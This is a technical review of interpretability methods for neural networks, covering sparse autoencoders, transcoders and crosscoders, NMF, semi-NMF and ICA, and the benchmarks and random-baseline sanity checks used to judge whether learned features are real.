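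Plain TopK may not suit an analyst who wants to be able to change the sparsity after training. Gao and colleagues found that the error rises substantially if $k$ is set well above its training value. They fixed this by training with two values of $k$ at once, which slightly reduced accuracy at the original $k$.

### Dead latents

A latent that no input activates receives no gradient, so it stays unused, like an unused atom in K-SVD. These dead latents are common in large autoencoders. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in an autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it. Dead latents waste computation and make the reconstruction worse.

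One remedy is to restart them. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave inactive latents new random directions every 15,000 steps. Gao and colleagues used two other measures. They initialised each encoder row to point the same way as its atom, so that a latent starts out responding to the direction it adds. They also gave dead latents something to learn from. A latent counts as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. On each input, the 512 or so dead latents with the largest encoder outputs produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, and the training loss becomes

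$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term, called AuxK, trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. It adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

The same kind of network can also take in one activation and predict another. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output,

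$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx D\,z(x) + b.$$

A transcoder approximates an MLP's mapping from input to output with a few active latents, whereas an autoencoder trained on the MLP's output represents only that output. This makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

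A crosscoder computes one code for several activations at once, such as the residual stream at several layers:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_\ell W_\ell x_\ell + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell.$$

Each latent has a separate atom for every layer, so an analyst can follow a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer. The activations can also come from two models processing the same text. A latent whose atom is long in one model and close to zero in the other suggests a difference between them.

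### From BERT to GPT-4

The first dictionaries for transformers came from ordinary sparse coding, not autoencoders. In 2021 Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied it to the activations of BERT, an early language model. Some of the atoms they found separated the senses of a word, and others corresponded to sentence patterns or to dependencies across a longer text.

Two papers from 2023 made sparse autoencoders popular. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Shu and colleagues recount that one of this transformer's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Both groups found that latents were easier to interpret than neurons.

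In 2024 the method reached commercial models. Templeton and colleagues applied their 34 million latents to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found one that activated on sycophantic praise, such as "a generous and gracious man". Gao and colleagues trained their 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Typical latents in GPT-2 small included ones for text inside nested quotation marks and for a word that breaks a repeated pattern. In the larger GPT-4, they tended to find more complex latents, which activated on one concept in several languages or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. They also found that a larger model needs more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

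Later projects have covered more layers and more kinds of model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides autoencoders for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Others have done similar work on Llama 3.1. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters and includes transcoders. Small autoencoders are still common in research. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a ready-made one with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70m. For Mamba-130m, which is not a transformer, the researchers found no good public autoencoder for the middle layers, so they trained one with 12,288 latents.

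### What a single pass costs

The three-atom example showed that a one-step encoder cannot detect the slanted atom without sometimes responding to the others. O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version. If there are more features than dimensions, two or more features can be active at once, and the dictionary is good enough for a solver to recover every code, then no encoder consisting of one matrix and one simple non-linear function can recover them all. The matrix may output thousands of numbers, but they can vary in only as many independent ways as the activation has dimensions, and the non-linear function is applied to each number separately. The difference between the encoder's codes and the best ones is called the amortisation gap.

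The theorem covers every possible code, so the gap could be small on the inputs that matter. In simulations with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that ordinary sparse coding matched the true weights more than 10% better than an autoencoder did.

They also compared encoders on GPT-2 small, with 16,896 latents each. An encoder with an extra hidden layer reached an error of 0.055 with 31 active latents on average, against 0.061 with 36 for the standard encoder. Its latents were also much easier for a language model to label. An iterative sparse-coding method had a higher error, 0.070, but it used fewer active latents and they had tuned it little. A more powerful encoder might compute something from the activation that the network never computes, and neither a low error nor a good label would reveal this.

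*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) returns to classical coding by building matching pursuit into the encoder. The resulting design, MP-SAE, still trains the dictionary by gradient descent. We can see the benefit with our three atoms and the item $(3, 4)$. If the rows of a TopK encoder equal the atoms, the outputs are 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 2$, the encoder keeps four of the north atom and five of the slanted atom, which add up to $(3, 8)$ because part of the item is counted twice. Matching pursuit takes five of the slanted atom, which leaves no remainder.

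With 25 times as many latents as dimensions, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs at the same sparsity on four image models. Adding steps after training kept improving MP-SAE's reconstruction, whereas TopK's could get worse. Costa and colleagues then built an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parent concepts had three children each. L1 and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into their children. A Matryoshka autoencoder separated the levels but gave siblings atoms that partly opposed each other. MP-SAE recovered the whole structure unless the siblings were very similar.

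A straightforward implementation is slower because it compares the residual with every atom at every step. The method is also greedy, so it can make the same mistake on $(1, 1)$ as before. Costa and colleagues don't claim that the design is generally better, and their results on language models are preliminary.

An analyst can keep a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replace its encoder with a better solver. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with orthogonal matching pursuit and obtained better reconstructions, though these don't guarantee more accurate codes. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, generated data from known features and ran FISTA on dictionaries from trained autoencoders. The resulting codes were hardly closer to the true ones than the encoders' codes. FISTA recovered the true codes almost perfectly when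 given the true dictionary, so the learned atoms were at fault. More training data didn't fix the autoencoders' atoms. Classical dictionary learning did well with a few hundred features, but with 5,000 its atoms were also mostly wrong.

This makes the encoder secondary for interpreting the atoms. A better solver is still worth trying for reconstructing activations accurately, because it requires no retraining.

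### How good is the reconstruction?

The simplest measure of fit is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Some papers give the length of the error relative to the length of the activation instead, without squaring. The numbers are not interchangeable: a relative error of 0.3 means that only 9% of the squared length is missing.

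Larger dictionaries explain more variance, but some may remain unexplained at any size. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, and it fit much better when they included a term for error that extra latents cannot reduce. With 128 active latents, this term is about 18% of the variance. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, or structure of another kind. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* divides the unexplained part for one Gemma model into features the dictionary lacks, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and error that it cannot. Some of that last error comes from the encoder.

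Variance is also an imperfect guide to importance, since a small component of an activation can have a large effect on the network's output. Researchers therefore replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Some train the autoencoder to preserve the model's original predictions.

Many papers report the result as the fraction of loss recovered,

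$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}},$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the whole activation. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They prefer to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the autoencoder inserted.

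The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when zeros replace the activations and to 2.2 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces them. The autoencoder has recovered 98% of the loss. But if a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss of such models by 0.2, the model with the autoencoder inserted performs like one trained with 10% of the compute. The figures for GPT-4 are similar. The autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss, and the resulting model performed like one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

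The argument for the compute measure is that late improvements in a language model's loss are small but take a lot of compute, and they include many of the abilities that make a large model worth interpreting. These improvements barely register in the fraction of loss recovered relative to an ablated model. The measured damage also comes from inserting an autoencoder at a single layer, while an analyst tracing a computation may have to insert them at several. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* estimates that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may require billions or trillions of features.

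Still, nobody knows how the loss depends on the number of features, so losing 90% of the compute does not mean missing 90% of the features. Converting loss to compute also requires a family of comparable models with known training compute, which OpenAI had and most researchers lack. This may be why such figures remain rare. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) repeats the GPT-4 figure, and in 2026 Mendoza-Smith still measured recovery from a zeroed activation. One of his compressed dictionaries for Qwen2.5-3B has only seven non-zero entries per atom and keeps 84% of the recovery of a full dictionary. The missing 16% could be enormous if measured in compute.

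### Labelling the latents

A trained autoencoder has thousands or millions of unnamed latents, so researchers have a language model label them. O'Neill and colleagues showed GPT-4o the ten tokens that activated a latent most strongly, along with the output tokens that its atom makes more or less likely, and asked for a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o received the explanation and at least ten new examples, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. They scored these predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) with recall (the share of real activations that the label predicts). Over 500 latents per encoder, the median F1 was about 0.6 for the standard autoencoder and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer.

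Such a score depends heavily on the examples. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method, which mostly rewarded recall, gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop". The F1 test can fail in the same way. If the label is "the word stop" and the five inactive examples are random sentences, the label will probably get a perfect score. If all five contain "stop" in other phrases, precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse because their latents are more specific, so broad labels fit them less well.

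Checking precision with a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues also tried a method that uses less and writes explanations as text patterns. This method finds the shortest piece of text that still activates a latent, replaces any tokens that don't matter with wildcards, and tests the pattern on other text. One latent in GPT-2 small had a pattern with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another had a pattern with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, perhaps only because the latent's meaning was too complex for a pattern.

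They then combined labelling with the reconstruction test. They predicted each latent's activity from its pattern alone, decoded the predictions into an activation, and put that activation back into GPT-2 small. The combined test penalises vague labels as well as missing features. The patterns preserved more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens could, and larger, sparser autoencoders did better.

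A label based only on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. When Gao and colleagues looked at random activations, they judged that a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

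## Factorising activations without a sparse autoencoder: NMF, PCA and ICA

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of data, storage and compute to train. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion training tokens per autoencoder, roughly 20 million gigabytes of saved activations, and over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Older factorisation methods can run on a million activations, or even on a few hundred sentences, but they usually return far fewer components.

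### Adding without subtracting

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which geneticists use to extract mutational signatures, allows no negative numbers in the atoms or the weights:

$$\min_{D \ge 0,\ Z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - DZ\rVert_F^2.$$

The columns of $X$ are the items, and their entries must also be non-negative. There is no sparsity penalty, and the dictionary normally has fewer atoms than the data has dimensions.

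The problem is NP-hard, so solvers improve $Z$ and $D$ in turn and settle for a local minimum. The best-known method is Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates. With the dictionary fixed, the gradient of the error with respect to the codes is $D^\top DZ - D^\top X$. Neither term has negative entries. The first pushes the weights down and the second pushes them up. Lee and Seung's rule multiplies each weight by the ratio of the upward push to the downward one, and treats the atoms in the same way:

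$$Z \leftarrow Z \odot \frac{D^\top X}{D^\top D Z}, \qquad D \leftarrow D \odot \frac{XZ^\top}{DZZ^\top},$$

where $\odot$ and the fractions work entry by entry. Take the item $(1, 1)$, the east and north atoms, and starting weights of 0.5 and 2. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so both weights become 1, which is correct. A positive number multiplied by a ratio of non-negative numbers can't turn negative, so the method never has to correct a sign. A weight that reaches exactly zero stays there, however, and Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026), in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, note that the updates often converge slowly.

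NMF tends to find parts because its atoms can't cancel each other. If an atom contains something that an item lacks, no other atom can remove it, so the atom is useful only for items that contain everything in the atom. This favours small atoms that many items share.

Consider the items $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$, with two atoms allowed. To reproduce $(2, 0)$ exactly, NMF can use only atoms whose second entry is zero, so one atom must point east. By the same argument, the other must point north. The third item is one unit of each. PCA also reproduces all three items perfectly, but with the atoms $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, which are the sum of the axes and their difference. It builds $(0, 2)$ from 1.41 of the sum minus 1.41 of the difference, putting in some of the first coordinate and taking it out again. (This is PCA without its usual first step of subtracting the average item.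 The average here is $(1, 1)$, so after that step only the difference would be left to find.)

NMF found the axes because two of the items were pure examples, each containing only one part. If those items were $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ instead, the axes would still fit, but so would atoms pointing at those two items and many pairs in between. Barez and colleagues mention pure examples as one of the conditions under which the factorisation is provably unique.

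In practice, different solvers often agree. Lu and colleagues ran about 400 experiments on real and synthetic data and found distinct local minima in only four. But they counted two solutions as equivalent if one was a rotation of the other. A rotation, such as replacing two axes with their sum and difference, changes the atoms but not the reconstruction, so this agreement is less reassuring for someone who wants to interpret the atoms.

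### When activations take negative values

NMF suits activations that have just passed through a ReLU. Residual streams contain negative numbers, and so do the neurons of most recent language models. Semi-NMF handles these by keeping the weights non-negative and letting the atoms have any sign. The update for the atoms is then the method of optimal directions, plus a small constant that keeps the matrix inversion stable. The update for the weights is again a ratio of pushes:

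$$Z \leftarrow Z \odot \sqrt{\frac{[D^\top X]_+ + [D^\top D]_-Z}{[D^\top X]_- + [D^\top D]_+Z}},$$

where $[M]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and $[M]_-$ keeps the sizes of the negative ones.

Semi-NMF's extra freedom weakens the argument that it finds parts. Non-negative codes can reproduce only items that lie in the cone between the atoms. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses these cones to compare many methods. In the example with three items, NMF's cone has to be exactly the quadrant between east and north, but semi-NMF can use any wider cone. For instance, the atoms $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ also reproduce all three items perfectly, through cancellation between positive and negative entries. Semi-NMF therefore needs a further preference, such as one for sparse atoms or sparse codes, to select one solution. A ReLU autoencoder has the same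 sign rules, and its L1 penalty adds a preference for sparse codes.

### Looking for independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each item is a mixture of sources that vary independently. It first centres the data, then whitens them by rescaling them so that their variance is equal in every direction. PCA chooses directions by their variance, so it cannot distinguish between directions in whitened data. After whitening, ICA looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution as possible.

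This works because mixtures of independent sources are closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. A common measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and high for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally large. A source that is on 10% of the time has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, while an even mixture of two such sources has 2.6, so searching for directions with high kurtosis recovers the separate sources. If the sources are Gaussian, the whitened data have the same distribution in every direction and ICA can't separate them.

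Like PCA, standard ICA returns at most $d$ components (768 for GPT-2 small), so it must miss or merge some features if the network stores more than that. ICA also assumes that features are statistically independent, which is doubtful because a "labrador" feature never appears without a "dog" feature.

Early work on sparse autoencoders used ICA as a baseline and found it less interpretable than the autoencoders. Liu and Han argue that this result was partly due to the software. On a million activations from GPT-2 small, a standard ICA run converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length one raised this to 8, and counting a layer as converged once 95% of its components had settled raised it to 10. For the layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

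They then had experts label 50 random components from each of three models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The experts gave usable labels to 142 of the 150 components and confident labels to 127. They also tested labels on matched sentences. One component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a piece of advice about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner. The sample included only components that had converged. The audit covered only ICA, so it does not show how ICA compares with autoencoders.

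ICA can be compared with sparse autoencoders on two tests from SAEBench. In the first, a classifier has to recognise a topic from the few components that best separate it from other topics. ICA was competitive with public autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. A full set of ICA components spans the same space as a full set of principal components, so ICA's advantage over PCA has to come from a better choice of axes. The second test removes the components most associated with a topic and checks whether a probe for that topic gets worse by more than probes for other topics do. ICA did better than the autoencoders when few components were removed, but the autoencoders caught up and sometimes overtook ICA as more were removed. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

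ICA may also find single words and short phrases more easily than broad themes, because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. In all three models, the components with the highest kurtosis tended to need the least context to activate (correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). Later layers still contained many components that depended on longer context.

### Concepts in image classifiers

NMF has been used longest on image classifiers. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) explain one class at a time. They collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes, cut them into crops, and factorise the crops' activations after a ReLU. An atom's meaning is judged from the crops with the largest weights on it. For "chain saw", the atoms seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

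A recognisable atom may have no effect on the network's decision. To measure its effect, Fel and colleagues multiply the atoms' weights by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network. An atom's importance is its total Sobol index, the average share of the output's variance that remains when the other atoms' weights are held fixed. If an atom seems to mix several things, they take the crops that activate it most and factorise their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not have merged those things yet.

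They also tested whether the explanations help people predict the network's decisions on new images. Each score below is the accuracy of people who saw the explanations divided by the accuracy of people who saw none.

| Task | CRAFT | Best heatmap method | ACE (clusters image segments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Leaves that novices find hard to tell apart | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
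| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The first result is impressive, with accuracy rising from about 62% to 94%. The second is barely better than a heatmap's, and on the foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) showed that CRAFT, ACE and similar methods all solve a dictionary-learning problem under different constraints. Sparse autoencoders do too, with the constraint that an encoder must produce the codes. This lets researchers compare all these methods on the same measures.

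Reconstruction error is one such measure, but it is as imperfect a guide here as it is for autoencoders. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. FACE therefore adds a second term to the objective,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - DZ\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(h(X)\,\Vert\,h(DZ)\bigr),$$

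where $h$ is the rest of the network and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its predicted probabilities have moved. If the divergence for an image is 0.02, no class probability can have changed by more than 0.1. Lee and Seung's updates no longer apply, because the new term depends on the classifier, so Bhusal and colleagues use gradient descent and set any negative entries to zero after each step.

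With FACE, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class tested. For images of rabbits, the most important atom was the head with CRAFT and the fur with FACE. FACE's explanation probably better reflects what the classifier responds to, but preserving the predictions does not prove that the network computes with "fur" as a unit.

### Stability from archetypes

If two runs on the same data give different atoms, an analyst can't tell which to interpret. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how similar two dictionaries are by pairing their atoms to give the highest average cosine similarity. Identical dictionaries score 1. The team trained dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on activations from DINOv2, an image model, and compared four runs that differed only in their random seed.

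| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Convex NMF requires every atom to be a weighted average of data points, with no negative weights. The archetypal autoencoder uses the same rule. In an ordinary autoencoder, atoms can lie anywhere, including in directions where there are no data, and their positions vary between runs. Averaging over all the data would be too slow, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance from its average, and it reconstructs the data almost as well as TopK.

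The three stable methods gain stability with little apparent loss, but the last column may indicate a drawback. A coherence of 0.97 means that at least two atoms are nearly identical, and other measures in the study show that the atoms of these methods are concentrated in far fewer directions than those of the TopK autoencoder. Fel and colleagues regard this as useful structure. However, it also makes a close match for any atom easier to find in another run, so part of the gain in stability may come from atoms that resemble one another.

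A more persuasive test used collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, so the right answers were known. It measured how well the best single component could detect each object. On DINOv2, k-means scored 77%, PCA 80%, ICA 81%, the TopK autoencoder 81%, semi-NMF 83% and the relaxed archetypal autoencoder 94%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the older methods and the standard autoencoders had learned rather little. But each dictionary had exactly as many components as there were objects, and nobody knows that number for a real network.

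### Semi-NMF on language models

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) is the most direct comparison on language models. It applies semi-NMF to the activations of neurons inside an MLP, before the layer combines them into its output. Each atom is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and multiplying it by the MLP's output weights shows what the group adds to the residual stream. The paper keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each atom, about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

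The training set was only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Shafran and colleagues factorised the activations on these sentences into 100, 200, 300 or 400 atoms, for several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. They compared the results with large public autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and with small autoencoders that had the same training data and number of components as semi-NMF.

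**Detection.** GPT-4o-mini described each atom from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the atom's average similarity to the fitting sentences divided by its average similarity to the neutral ones. More than 75% of the semi-NMF atoms scored above zero, which counts as a success. Semi-NMF generally matched or beat the public autoencoders and outperformed the small ones.

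**Steering.** In Llama and Gemma, Shafran and colleagues added each atom to the model's activations at seven strengths, with both signs, while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well they expressed the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting, so it is zero if either rating is zero. On 50 examples, the ratings agreed well with human ones (rank correlation 0.8).

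The comparison also included a supervised method, difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of autoencoder at every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means.

| Semi-NMF on Llama-3.1-8B | Mean score by layer |
|---|---|
| Detection | layer 0: 2.99; layer 6: 1.67; layer 12: 0.81; layer 18: 2.35; layer 25: 1.89; layer 31: 0.48 |
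| Steering with fluency (maximum 2) | layer 0: 0.10; layer 8: 0.27; layer 16: 0.31; layer 23: 0.45; layer 31: 0.31 |

Semi-NMF scored highest on steering, but no method did very well. Even at the best layer, the average score was less than a quarter of the maximum.

The comparison may also have favoured semi-NMF. Its atoms came from clean sentences written to illustrate particular concepts, whereas the public autoencoders were judged on 100 random latents with labels from a public database. Each method was tested on its own concepts, so an obscure latent counted against the autoencoders even if the dictionary contained a better one. The small autoencoders avoid most of these problems, but 200 sentences is very little training data, and Shafran and colleagues had trouble finding settings that left the latents neither too dense nor dead. The safest conclusion is that semi-NMF makes much better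 use of a small dataset than a sparse autoencoder does.

Their experiment on days of the week gives stronger evidence that the groups of neurons affect the model's output. In GPT-2 Large, the atoms for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores (logits) for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six days.

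They also factorised the atoms, which merged specific atoms into general ones, the reverse of feature splitting. In Llama, general atoms also promoted 46% of the words that their specific atoms promoted, compared with 5% for unrelated atoms. But some overlap is expected, because the method builds the specific atoms out of the general ones.

### How the methods compare

The figures for stability and explained variance below come from the DINOv2 experiment, so they may not carry over to language models.

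| Method | Components | Data | Stability | Explained variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | At most $d$ | Modest | Same result every time, barring ties | Highest possible for the number of atoms, with dense codes | Very low |
| ICA | At most $d$ | 1 million activations | Some layers fail to converge | 100% with all $d$ components, but dense codes | Low |
| Semi-NMF | 100–400 in language models, 2,000 in DINOv2 | 200 sentences, or all of ImageNet | 0.93 | 67% | Low for small datasets, but new items need a solver |
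| TopK autoencoder | 2,000 in DINOv2, 16 million for GPT-4 | ImageNet, or 40 billion tokens | 0.54 | 90% | High to train, low to run |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 2,000 in DINOv2 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 89% | As for TopK, plus clustering |

ICA is a sensible choice for a first look at a layer, since it needs thousands of times less data than a Gemma Scope autoencoder. Semi-NMF suits a small set of texts on a known theme. Neither can yet replace a large autoencoder for building a detailed inventory of what a model represents.

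Nobody has tested NMF or semi-NMF at the scale of the largest autoencoders. Shafran and colleagues stopped at 400 atoms in their main tests, and in one layer of Gemma, detection got worse as the number of atoms rose. One practical obstacle is that standard semi-NMF stores a weight for every atom on every token, which would come to 640 million billion weights for 16 million atoms and 40 billion tokens. Online methods like that of Mairal and colleagues avoid storing them, and Valentin and colleagues have already scaled up K-SVD, so this obstacle may be avoidable. But until someone tests semi-NMF at that scale, we can't know whether it is stable because of the method or because its dictionaries are small.

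Fel and colleagues tested archetypal autoencoders only on image models, so it is also unclear whether the method would work on language models. It uses cluster centres to anchor its atoms, and a language model's activations may not cluster around typical objects as an image model's might.

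## Testing whether learned features are real

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well, and its atoms can have convincing labels, even if those atoms are not the components the network uses. Nobody has a list of a network's true features, so an analyst must rely on indirect checks. A sensible first step is to try the method on artificial data with known features. The analyst can then compare the trained autoencoder with a partly random one, train it again from a different random start, and vary its size and sparsity.

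### Hiding known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these features, each at a strength close to 1. Earlier tests of this kind typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes the features easier to recover. In one of the paper's two settings, all the features were equally common. In the other, which is closer to real activations, the most common feature appeared in about 6% of the artificial activations and the rarest in about three per million.

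Four designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) were each trained with the correct number of features and the correct average sparsity. Recovery was measured by comparing each feature with the most similar atom.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, learned an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. In the long-tailed setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

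The long-tailed result is less bad than it sounds. By our calculation, in the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss more than half the features with little effect on its reconstructions. This is still a problem for anyone looking for a rare feature, because missing it would barely change the reconstruction error.

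Rarity can't explain the failures in the even setting. The encoder may be part of the reason. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the overlaps are so large that if the encoder's rows equalled the true atoms, dozens of inactive latents would respond as strongly as a typical active one. But TopK succeeded on the same data, so the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on how many latents each item can activate, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

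TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest atom was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others, although every design explained at least 84% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, because on real activations TopK did not clearly beat the random controls either.

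### Comparing with something random

A score means little until we know what a meaningless dictionary would get. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained ordinary autoencoders on real activations alongside three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen atoms.** The atoms keep random values and only the encoder learns.
- **Nearly frozen atoms.** Each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
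- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's rows stay random, so training can change only the atoms and the thresholds at which latents activate.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the best one or five latents identify a labelled concept, such as a positive review, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

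| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, a language model uses a latent's label to predict which texts activate that latent. The version with nearly frozen atoms scored 0.88 and the trained autoencoder scored 0.90, while guessing would score 0.5.

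Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders on the standard tests, but this is true only if one picks the best baseline for each test. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on one-latent probing and in 20 on causal editing, even though each comparison had only three training runs per version. Still, the margins are small given that the baselines are partly random. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that dictionary size inflates the probing scores, because among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with almost any concept.

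The baselines are also only partly random, because the encoder learns freely in both versions with frozen or nearly frozen atoms. The encoder determines when a latent activates, and the latent's label and probing score depend on those activations. A latent in these versions can therefore learn to detect mentions of deadlines and still add a meaningless direction to the reconstruction. When the encoder is frozen, interpretability falls sharply, and only about 30% of latents score above 0.7.

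Nearly frozen atoms aren't necessarily meaningless, either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting direction. But an atom can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only 0.31 with such a feature, and causal editing still scored 0.68 under that limit, so this objection doesn't weaken the editing result much. However, the editing test may swap many latents at once, so a good score doesn't show that any one of them has a clear meaning.

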